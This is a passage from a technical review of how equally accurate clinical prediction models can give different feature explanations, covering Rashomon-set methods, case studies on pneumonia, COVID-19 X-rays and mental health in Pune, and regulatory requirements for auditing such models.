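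The boosted models predicted a 70% to 80% chance of survival for patients with a normal APTT, and below 60% for patients whose APTT exceeded 40 seconds. Kobylińska and colleagues consider these models better on this point, although their AUCs were lower than the forest's. They advise researchers to choose the model that best fits medical knowledge or to use several models together. Choosing by plausibility is risky with ten candidate models and 101 patients. In the hospital mortality study, naive Bayes had the most plausible fever curve, possibly only because of its mathematical form.

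The researchers repeated the procedure on four other medical datasets. Between the three most different models, the PDI averaged over all features was 0.31 to 0.42 for a COVID-19 dataset and 0.16 to 0.19 for a heart disease dataset. The researchers used the procedure to pick models that differed, so two typical models in the same sets would disagree less.

### A range and a partial order for three models

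Picking out a few contrasting models shows what kinds of disagreement exist, but it does not summarise the whole set. Suppose that three tied models give one patient these attributions, all of which raise the predicted risk:

| | Age | Urea | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Range | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
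| Average | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Age ranks above urea and creatinine in every model, even though the ranges for age and urea overlap. A partial order keeps only such unanimous comparisons, so it places age above both laboratory values. It leaves urea and creatinine unordered because model 1 ranks urea higher and the other two rank creatinine higher.

Averaging the attributions, as in DASH, would rank urea above creatinine, although two of the three models rank creatinine higher. Averaging the ranks would put creatinine above urea, with a mean rank of 2.33 against 2.67. A partial order avoids choosing between these two averages.

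### Model class reliance

The oldest of the formal summaries is a range. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, first define a single model's reliance on a feature:

MR(f) = (expected loss after switching the feature's values between patients) / (ordinary expected loss).

An MR of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and an MR of 2 means its loss doubles without the feature's information. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest MR in the Rashomon set. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model in the family relies on the feature, and if the upper end is close to 1, none relies on it much.

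In the kidney example, the interval starts at 1 and has no upper end. It starts at 1 because some tied models ignore urea. It has no upper end because weights of 5 and −4 on urea and creatinine give the same scores as 0.8 and 0.2, and the weights can keep growing in this way. An analyst would have to restrict their size to get a finite interval. Fisher and colleagues also propose a conditional version, which switches a feature's values only between patients who match on the other features. Patients with the same creatinine also have the same urea, so switching changes nothing and the interval shrinks to 1. This means that no good model needs urea when it has creatinine, although the first interval shows that a good model may still rely on urea heavily.

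Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending using a secret formula. They fitted flexible models to its published scores and examined all those that reproduced the scores well. They concluded that race, sex and features that might stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their good models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

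### Shapley variable importance clouds

*Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the range with a "cloud" of importance values, one for each model whose loss is at most 5% above the lowest. The researchers measure importance with SAGE, which uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's reduction in loss among the features. To summarise the cloud, they treat each model as a separate study in a meta-analysis. They report a weighted average for each feature and a 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the importance would lie in another model from the set.

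They tested the method on 20,000 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV database. The task was to predict death within 24 hours from 21 variables. Using 17,000 of the patients, they fitted a logistic regression, then sampled 350 models that performed nearly as well by randomly varying its weights and discarding any model whose loss was too large. They measured importance on the other 3,000 patients.

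Six of the top seven variables in the best model's SHAP ranking were also in the cloud's top seven. Creatinine ranked 14th in the best model and 13th in the cloud's average, so it looks minor in both summaries. But it was among the top seven in 19 of the 350 models. In those 19 models taken together, creatinine ranked sixth, while haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells, ranked lower than before. A hospital that wanted a model based on creatinine could therefore have one with little loss of performance.

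The 19 models are about 5% of the sample, but that share does not estimate the chance that a newly trained model would rely on creatinine. The researchers adjusted their sampling to represent the whole range of permitted losses well, and a different adjustment could give a different share. They also take absolute importance values for strongly correlated features, on the hypothesis that large negative values are artefacts of the correlation. If that hypothesis is wrong for a feature, the feature could look important in models that it makes worse.

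The method, *ShapleyVIC*, is useful for selecting features. *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores* (2022) uses the pooled values to build a risk score for early death or unplanned readmission. A simple score may be preferable here even if it is slightly less accurate.

### The Rashomon importance distribution

A cloud from one sample of patients still depends on that sample. The Rashomon importance distribution, which Donnelly, Katta, Rudin and Browne proposed in 2023, allows for this by redrawing the patients with replacement many times and finding the Rashomon set for each redrawn sample. For every value k, the analyst calculates the share of models in which the feature's importance is at most k, then averages the shares over the samples:

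P(k) = average over samples of (models with importance ≤ k) / (all models in that sample's Rashomon set).

In the example above, with only one sample, P for urea is 1/3 at 0.2, 2/3 at 0.3 and 1 at 0.6. A single unusual model can greatly widen a range, but it has little effect on this distribution if the set is large. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments have shown methods of this kind can recover the true importance of variables, provided that no important variable is missing from the data.

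### Consensus partial orders

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, accept only statements that hold in every model of the Rashomon set. They first drop any feature whose attribution is positive in one good model and negative in another. Among the rest, feature j ranks above feature i for a given case if

|φ_i(f)| ≤ |φ_j(f)| for every f in the Rashomon set.

In one test, five neural networks were trained on synthetic data in which two features had equal and symmetrical effects. The same feature ranked higher in four of the networks, but the other ranked higher in the fifth, which was the second most accurate. Averaging either the attributions or the ranks put one feature first, while the partial order correctly left the two unordered.

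Census data on income gave a more realistic result. Laberge and colleagues considered all random forests that combined at least 798 of 1,000 trees, which kept the error within about three percentage points of the best. About 54% of the statements a single model would support about the signs and order of the features held across all of these forests. For one high earner, years of education had the largest attribution in every forest. For another person, the average forest gave self-employment a negative attribution, but some forests gave it a positive one, so the partial order omitted it.

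Requiring unanimity means that one model can block a comparison on which 999 others agree, but a majority rule can produce contradictions. Suppose that one model ranks urea, creatinine and age in that order, a second ranks creatinine, age and urea, and a third ranks age, urea and creatinine. Two of the three models put urea above creatinine, two put creatinine above age, and two put age above urea, so there is no consistent order. Unanimous comparisons can never form such a cycle. Laberge and colleagues also prove that whenever the partial order ranks a pair, averaging the attributions or the ranks gives the same order. The partial order therefore differs from these averages only by leaving some pairs unranked.

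### How far a tie leaves the explanation open

A large Rashomon set lets researchers choose a model for the conclusion it supports, a practice Sharma and colleagues (2024) called x-hacking. The freedom to choose is greatest with automated machine learning (AutoML) packages, which train many models and return the best. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) measured this freedom for two such packages, AutoGluon and H2O.

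For each feature, they calculate the share of near-best models that rank it among their k most important features. They then take the feature with the highest share and subtract that share from 1:

XHack = 1 − max over features of (near-best models with the feature in the top k) / (all near-best models).

If the score is 0.6, even the most widely shared feature is in the top k of only 40% of the models. The score measures how much the explanation can vary among models that tie on performance, whether or not anybody intends to exploit that variation.

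Models can have an XHack score of 0 and still rank features differently. In the example with three models, age always ranks first, so XHack is 0 for k = 1, but the models disagree about which feature comes second. A score of 1, which Woźnica and colleagues describe as the case where any story is possible, cannot occur. Each model places k of the p features in its top k, so the share of models that place a feature there averages k/p across features, and the highest share is at least k/p. XHack therefore cannot exceed 1 − k/p, which is 0.7 for ten features and k = 3.

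The benchmark covered 28 datasets, some of them medical, and tolerances from 1% to 25% of the best score. The packages' best models had nearly the same average AUC, 0.856 for AutoGluon and 0.852 for H2O. With small tolerances, AutoGluon's XHack was close to zero on most datasets, while H2O's was clearly higher and varied more across datasets. Both rose with the tolerance, but H2O's stayed higher. H2O's near-best models also disagreed more in their predictions, so part of the difference between their explanations was to be expected.

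Woźnica and colleagues limited H2O to 20 models because it ran out of memory. The smaller sets probably did not cause H2O's higher scores, because a few models are more likely than many to agree by chance, which lowers the score. Two rankings score 0 if they share at least one of their top three features, and two random rankings of ten features do so 71% of the time.

More seriously, they measured importance differently for the two packages. They used permutation importance for every AutoGluon model. For H2O, they used permutation importance for combined models, a measure based on weights for neural networks, and the package's own estimates for the rest. Some of H2O's disagreement may therefore come from comparing different measures, as they acknowledge. The share of neural networks in H2O's near-best sets also grew from 12% at a tolerance of 1% to 30% at 15%, so the mix of measures changed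 with the tolerance. Like the reliability score R(x), XHack depends on which models are available. The result is good evidence that the room for choice differs between datasets and grows with the tolerance, but weaker evidence that H2O is the riskier package.

### Testing explanations against the models' behaviour

When tied models have different explanations, an analyst may want to know whether the models also behave differently. To test this, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) adapted a software testing technique in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. Metamorphic testing checks whether outputs change as they should relative to each other, so it is useful when nobody knows the correct output.

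The researchers trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality, and kept those with a mean squared error within 15% of the lowest. All 16 remaining house-price models were boosted trees. Of the remaining wine-quality models, 16 were random forests or similar ensembles and 11 were boosted trees. The researchers explained each model with SHAP and LIME, then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and recorded the change in the prediction.

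They checked five expectations:

- Shifting the feature with the largest attribution should change the prediction more than shifting the one with the smallest.
- If two models have the same leading feature, shifting it should move both predictions in the same direction.
- If two models have different leading features, their sensitivity to those features should differ accordingly.
- Shifting a feature with almost no attribution should change little.
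- For the top two features, the ratio of the changes should match the ratio of the attributions.

| Share of failures | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest against smallest attribution | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Same leading feature | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Different leading features | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
| Almost no attribution | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
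| Ratio of the top two | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Under SHAP, only 10% of model pairs for the houses and 12% for the wines had different leading features. Under LIME, the figures were 3% and less than 1%. These rates are low partly because the models were similar: most model families had dropped out, and many of the remaining models differed only in their random seed.

Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations within a Rashomon set are often artefacts of the explanation method, because the models' sensitivity to features rarely matched the different features that the explanations ranked first. This is doubtful because even exact SHAP values can fail their sensitivity tests. Suppose a linear model has weights of 0.3 on urea and 0.5 on creatinine, both features average 0, and a patient has values of 3 and 1. The attributions are 0.9 and 0.5, so urea ranks first.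 But raising urea by 1 changes the prediction by 0.3, while raising creatinine by 1 changes it by 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues identified this gap between comparing a patient with the average and predicting the effect of a change.

The tests are therefore more useful for checking whether an attribution suits a particular question. If a clinician wants to know what would happen after a small change in creatinine, a failed test is a good reason not to rely on SHAP, even when its values are correct.

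### Features that nobody measured

The summaries so far describe models that use the available features, so they can mislead if an important feature is missing, even when they cover the whole Rashomon set. Donnelly and colleagues show this with data on credit risk. When the only feature was the share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance, it was important in every good model. After they added other features, some good models did not rely on it.

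The UNIVERSE method bounds a feature's importance in the true relationship, which includes features missing from the data. Suppose a hospital's data lack a measure of frailty, and risk depends on urea differently in frail and robust patients. The true relationship then consists of two models, one for each group. Neither model predicts well for all patients together, so both may fall outside a narrow Rashomon set. But if the analyst widens the tolerance enough to include both models, the range of importance over the larger set covers urea's importance in each.

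The analyst must therefore state the largest loss that such a group model could have over all patients. Donnelly and colleagues then widen the bounds further to allow for sampling error, for the penalty on complex models, and for differences between the groups in the distribution of the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, the sampling allowance on the tolerance is

√( ln(C/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of cases, C is an upper limit on the number of models within the tolerance, and δ is the accepted chance of missing one. With C = 10 and δ = 0.1, the allowance is 0.015 for the 10,459 people in the credit data. For the 101 patients with HLH it would be 0.15, even if only ten models qualified. Adding 15 percentage points to the permitted error would admit many poor models, so the method would have little to offer for such a rare disease.

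Donnelly and colleagues tested the bounds on four datasets in which they had created a hidden feature and therefore knew its true importance. The full method met its target on all four, with bounds that contained the true importance at least 80% of the time. It often fell short when they left out some of the allowances. But they gave the method the correct values for the largest loss and for the difference between groups, which an analyst with real data would have to guess.

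In the credit data, every good model relied on an external risk score that banks often have to pay for. The best model was wrong for 29% of people. When the largest permitted error was 32%, the lower bound on the score's importance reached zero. This means that the data cannot rule out a replacement for the score, but nobody has shown that a suitable feature exists, so Donnelly and colleagues go too far in concluding that other features could easily replace it.

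### Tolerances, missing models and single families

All of these summaries depend on a tolerance, and the studies used very different ones: 0.04 in AUC for HLH, 5% of the loss for intensive care, and 15% of the squared error for house prices. For linear regression, Laberge and colleagues show that the range of an attribution widens with the square root of the extra loss allowed, as the range of a weight did in the formula from Brunet and colleagues. Allowing four times as much extra loss doubles the range, so an attribution of 0.3 that varies by 0.15 in either direction at a tolerance of 1% would vary by 0.30 at 4%, and its sign would no longer be certain. Laberge and colleagues choose a tolerance at which a small increase would not remove many more statements. A more transparent solution is to plot the range against the tolerance, as Donnelly and colleagues do for the credit score, so that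 readers can see where a conclusion stops holding.

Examining only some of the near-best models usually makes agreement look stronger than it is. If 1% of near-best models reverse the order of two features, ten randomly chosen models will all agree on the order 90% of the time, while 350 will all agree only 3% of the time. For linear regression, an exact formula gives the extremes without sampling, and for small decision trees a computer can list every good model. These methods are not available for larger models. Even the census result for random forests covers only part of the Rashomon set, since some forests with fewer than 798 trees may also be accurate enough.

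Most of the methods also examine one model family at a time, although the largest disagreements in the 24-dataset comparison were between families. A range of importance values from logistic regressions cannot show how important a feature would be to a neural network. The range may also miss the true importance if the family is wrong for the data. In simulations by Fisher and colleagues, ranges from linear models usually covered the true value when the real relationship was moderately curved, but not when it was strongly curved, and larger samples generally made the errors worse.

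Some work has extended the methods to more complex models. Ning, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models*, adapted their clouds to models other than regressions. Donnelly (2026), in *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, describes an efficient way to build large sets of near-best image classifiers of one interpretable type. Users can then pick a model that avoids a known error. Fisher and colleagues regard calculating model class reliance exactly for neural networks in general as an open problem.

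### A range instead of a reason

A clinician who asks why a patient has a high predicted risk may not be satisfied with a range of attributions. In their earlier study of driving, Spieker and colleagues proposed asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, instead of why this particular model made it. That question suits a researcher who wants to learn about a disease, but a clinician deciding whether to trust a warning still needs the attribution of the model in use.

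A report can combine the two. In the example with three models, a hospital that uses model 1 could report that age contributed most and urea second, and add that only age keeps its rank in the other good models. If urea's attribution ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 across the good models, the clinician would still know that urea raised the predicted risk in all of them. If it ranged from −0.2 to 0.4, the direction of its effect would also depend on the choice of model, and the hospital should not present urea as a reason the patient is at risk.

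## When equally accurate models agree: mental health, pneumonia and COVID-19

If a feature keeps its rank in every good model a hospital has tried, the ranking does not depend on which of those models the hospital chose. The feature may still not matter to the disease, because models trained on the same patients can all learn the same misleading pattern.

### Three boosted models in Pune

In *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder*, Deshmukh, Mahajan and Wani (2026) surveyed 1,600 adults in informal settlements in Pune, India, 100 from each of 16 neighbourhoods. They trained ten models to predict poor wellbeing (13.7% of participants), moderate to severe anxiety (17.8%) and moderate to severe insomnia (20.6%) from 18 features, such as sleep, working hours, occupation and religion. They tested each model on one neighbourhood at a time after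 training it on the other 15, then pooled the predictions.

LightGBM had the highest AUC for all three outcomes. Deshmukh and colleagues ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value in LightGBM and two other boosted models, XGBoost and gradient boosting, and compared the three rankings. Most clinical papers would have explained only LightGBM.

| | Poor wellbeing | Anxiety | Insomnia |
|---|---|---|---|
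| AUC, LightGBM | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| AUC, XGBoost | 0.963 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| AUC, gradient boosting | 0.950 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| AUC, k-nearest neighbours | 0.956 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| AUC, support vector machine | 0.954 | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| AUC, random forest | 0.952 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| AUC, logistic regression | 0.923 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| Spearman correlation between the boosted models | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.86 to 0.95 |

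They conclude that their broad findings about which predictors matter do not depend on using LightGBM. This is fair for boosted trees, but boosted tree models usually agree more with each other than with models from other families.

The paper describes the three models as indistinguishable under DeLong's test for every outcome, but its results show only one such pair, LightGBM and XGBoost for anxiety (p = 0.16). The test is unreliable on cross-validation predictions like these, so it is probably better to define a tie here by a tolerance in AUC. With a tolerance of 0.01, the three models tie for anxiety and insomnia, but no model ties with LightGBM for poor wellbeing.

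The choice of models also made agreement more likely. For anxiety, logistic regression's AUC was only 0.006 below gradient boosting's, and a tolerance of 0.015 would have included it, along with a support vector machine and AdaBoost. For poor wellbeing, gradient boosting ranked sixth of the ten models. The researchers' rule was to use the three best tree-based models, so they should have used the random forest instead. The two have nearly the same AUC, but a random forest tends to spread importance across correlated features while boosting concentrates it, so including the random forest would have been a harder test of agreement.

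### What a correlation of 0.84 can hide

The six features with the best average ranks for poor wellbeing were:

| Feature | LightGBM | XGBoost | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Occupation | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Family type | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Working hours | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Chronic illness | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Family history of mental illness | 10 | 5 | 4 |

The feature rankings from LightGBM and XGBoost have a correlation of 0.84, although one model ranks chronic illness third and the other ninth. Much of the correlation comes from agreement on the least important features, since both models put education, debt and physical activity in the last three places. Among the nine features with the best average ranks, the correlation is only 0.37. Correlations usually fall when a list is shortened, but these nine are the features that a health programme might act on.

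Deshmukh and colleagues state that the three models had the same leading feature for every outcome. Their tables show this only for poor wellbeing. Gradient boosting ranked a family history of mental illness above sleep for anxiety, and XGBoost ranked participation in a social group above working hours for insomnia. The agreement on anxiety is still strong, since all three models have the same five leading features in slightly different orders. Deshmukh and colleagues plot the signed values only for LightGBM, so it is unknown whether the models also agree on the direction of each effect.

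### Neighbourhoods that resemble each other

The AUCs are suspiciously high for a questionnaire about habits and circumstances. Deshmukh and colleagues investigated why and found that chronic illness, religion, social group participation and screen time had correlations of 0.35 to 0.61 with the outcomes, while earlier studies generally report 0.05 to 0.20. They traced these high correlations to the neighbourhoods, which fell into a few repeating profiles with similar outcome rates and feature distributions.

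An invented example shows how such profiles can mislead every model. Suppose there are four profiles, each shared by four neighbourhoods. In one profile, 50% of people are anxious and 80% belong to a minority religion. In the other three, 7% are anxious and 5% belong to it. Within each neighbourhood, religion makes no difference to anxiety. Across the whole sample, however, 43% of the minority are anxious, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the correlation between religion and anxiety is 0.37.

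A boosted tree, a logistic regression and a neural network trained on these data without the neighbourhood's name would all use religion, because it helps identify the profile. Comparing more model families would therefore not expose the problem. Holding out one neighbourhood would not either, because the training data would still include three others with the same profile. In the real study, LightGBM's AUCs changed by at most 0.004 when the researchers held out whole neighbourhoods instead of randomly chosen people. They had expected a larger drop and interpret its absence as a weakness of the test, not as evidence that the model would work elsewhere.

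Social group participation was among the top three features for insomnia in all three boosted models. Isolated people may sleep badly, or the feature may only be a proxy for living in certain neighbourhoods. The repeating profiles could even come from a data-processing error, which Deshmukh and colleagues want an audit to check for. The three models would agree in each of these cases, so the researchers call for a test in an independent population before anyone uses the models for screening.

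### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known older case involved a real pattern that did not mean what it seemed to mean. In the 1990s, an American project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system that learned readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

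According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the doctors about the rule at its next meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died less often than other patients.

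In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. They trained five types of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
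| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with interactions | 0.858 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, all five models tie. The last model has the form

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j),

where each f_j is a curve for one feature and each f_ij is a surface for a pair of features. Anyone can plot the curves and see exactly how the model uses each feature. The plot for asthma showed that it lowered the risk. The logistic regression in the original project had learned the same thing, as had the rule-based system, so three quite different kinds of model agreed on a conclusion that would be dangerous for deciding whom to send home.

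They agreed because the outcome they were trained to predict was death after the care that patients actually received. Suppose that pneumonia would kill 20% of patients with asthma on an ordinary ward and 5% in intensive care, and that 90% of them go to intensive care. Their observed death rate is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%,

which is lower than the average of 10.9%. A model that gave these patients the medically sensible risk of 20% would add (0.20 − 0.065)² = 0.018 to its mean squared error among them. The test set has the same problem, because doctors treated those patients in the same way. Held-out accuracy thus favours the model that calls asthma protective over the one that calls it dangerous.

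This argument applies most strictly to the best-fitting model. If few patients have asthma, a model that doesn't use it may lose so little accuracy that it still ties with the best one. That model could still learn part of the pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease, which were also features, so it isn't necessarily safer. For the same reason, removing asthma and retraining might only hide the problem. Caruana and colleagues recommend editing the trained model, either by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

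The original project could not do this with its neural networks. The researchers had no way to inspect the networks, but assumed that they had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew how to correct for asthma, and worried more that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. The new model gave this worry some support, because it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the earlier project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

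Some of the model's other curves reflect how the hospitals kept records. A blood urea value of 0 meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, presumably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look well. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and no recorded values fell between 40 and 120. Equally accurate models trained on these records could all learn from such codes.

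A modern SHAP plot with signed values might have revealed the asthma pattern in a neural network, but comparing importance rankings would not have, because the models could all rank asthma in the same place and all give it the sign that alarmed the doctors.

Whether the asthma effect is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthma does predict fewer deaths. But a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen to the patient without it.

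### X-ray markers and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned.

They copied the usual way of collecting training data. The 408 positive images came from an online collection taken largely from scientific publications, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. In an interview with the Allen School (2021), the computer science department where the three worked, Janizek called this worst-case confounding. A network that identified only the source of each image, and used no information about the lungs, would have a perfect AUC of 1.

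The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. If performance is measured as the AUC above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, a nearly perfect network would drop to about 0.75. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region, and those networks did badly on the first dataset.

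The loss was just as large for two simpler models, an older and smaller network and a logistic regression. The regression used features from a network trained on everyday photographs, so it was not a completely independent check. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that architecture had a limited impact, while changing the data had a sizable one. The researchers had audited hundreds of models, most of which were small variations on one design.

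To see what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that compares each image with many reference images instead of one. The attributions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Those letters looked different in the positive and negative collections. Janizek told the Allen School that a few attributions would not have been enough to find the problem, because a network can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays.

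The researchers then tested the attributions by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and recording the change in the predicted log odds of COVID-19.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 |
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about a million |
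| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 710 |

As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. These are single examples, but they show directly that a marker can dominate a prediction.

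Published models had similar problems. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three of them, DarkCovidNet, CoroNet and COVIDNet, and found that all three performed much worse on outside data. A clinical review of 500 attribution maps found that they commonly highlighted bones and soft tissue rather than the cloudy areas in both lungs that are typical of COVID-19. In one example, DarkCovidNet correctly gave a patient a 94% probability of the disease, but its map highlighted such irrelevant features. Different designs trained on similar open data had failed in similar ways, although none of these studies measured how closely the models' attributions matched.

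### Outside data that share the shortcut

Outside data can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. The 2018 study *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that a network trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system reached 0.861 on the first test. The rule would be useless within any single hospital because every patient would get the same score.

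If the third system had shared the same difference between sites, the network might have kept its high AUC. *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about outside datasets in general, and adds that a network with high overall accuracy on such a dataset may still always fail on some subset of the images.

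DeGrave and colleagues found two possible shortcuts of this kind, the patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or from back to front. Networks could recognise both in images from new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, it can raise the AUC in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. Their argument is solid for the half of the performance that disappeared on outside data. It is less certain for the rest, because they showed that the networks could have used these shortcuts but did not show how much they did.

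Good results on outside data are still useful. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the model's own source, and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on three outside datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in contrast and sharpness between positive and negative images. It found none in data from those three sources, but did find them in COVIDx, the open collection used for several early models. An AUC of 0.82 looks poor beside the early results, but there is much better evidence that it reflects the disease.

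### What agreement can rule out

A simple calculation shows how much agreement between tied models should change our beliefs about why a feature ranks high. Suppose a feature ranks high in one model for one of three reasons: it matters medically (prior probability 40%), it reflects a quirk of the data (30%), or it ranked high by chance in training (30%). Suppose also that other tied models would rank it high 90% of the time in the first two cases and 20% of the time in the third.

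| | Matters medically | Quirk of the data | Chance in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before comparing models | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| If the models agree | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| If the models disagree | 13% | 10% | 77% |

Agreement makes chance in training an unlikely explanation. It raises the probabilities of the medical explanation and of a quirk by the same factor, so the odds between those two remain 4 to 3. More models would not change those odds, as long as they all learn from the same data.

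Disagreement is more informative about the ranking than agreement, because it shows that the data and the tolerance do not determine which feature should come first. It does not show that the features are medically unimportant, since urea and creatinine can swap ranks even if both reflect real kidney disease.

Telling a medical effect from a quirk of the data requires a test that would give a different result for each. For the X-ray markers, researchers can use images from a hospital with different markers or edit the image. For the Pune models, they could survey another city where the neighbourhoods do not follow the same profiles. If social group participation still predicted insomnia there, a quirk of the original sample would be a much less likely explanation.

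Neither kind of test would have exposed the asthma problem. Another hospital would probably also send patients with asthma to intensive care, so the models would predict well there and asthma would still appear protective. Changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in the input would lower the predicted risk, which would only confirm that the attribution describes the model correctly. Both tests lack information about patients with asthma who did not receive intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise care to obtain such data. In this case, doctors who knew how their hospitals treated these patients provided the decisive information.

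A trial is more feasible for some of the features in the Pune survey. Sleep was the first or second most important feature for anxiety in all three boosted models, but the survey recorded sleep and anxiety at the same time, and anxious people often sleep badly. Researchers could offer a randomly chosen group of participants help with sleeping longer, then compare their anxiety with that of the other participants a few months later.

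## What an auditor of a clinical model should check

An auditor needs to compare tied models to check whether the feature ranking depends on the choice of model, and to use outside data or clinical knowledge to check whether all the models share a misleading pattern. As of December 2026, the main rules and reporting standards for clinical models do not require comparing a model's explanation with those of equally accurate models, so an auditor has to ask for this comparison.

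### What the rules require

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist of 27 items for papers on clinical prediction models, covers the data and the model's choice, tuning and performance. Under item 12e, authors should specify how they evaluated performance and, if relevant, compared the performance of several models, but they don't have to compare explanations. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, cite this item as a requirement for transparent explanation, which it is not. They also note, more accurately, that the checklist is mainly about describing methods completely, not about interpretability.

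US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation. A list of SHAP values might help with this review, but the guidance does not recommend checking whether a model that performs equally well would give a different list.

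The 2024 US health IT rule, HTI-1, applies to developers of certified health record software. If they supply a predictive tool, they must tell users about its input features, intended use, validation and performance, and they must manage risks that include poor intelligibility. The rule does not require feature attributions or a comparison of them across models. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the information requirements, so an auditor should confirm which are still in force.

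Article 13 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. The instructions must also include, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Although the article does not mention alternative models, Caraker and colleagues argue that providers must disclose unstable SHAP rankings as a "known and foreseeable circumstance" under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). But that point concerns circumstances that affect accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The next point, on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, seems a better basis, though it would cover an unstable explanation only if acting on it could harm someone.

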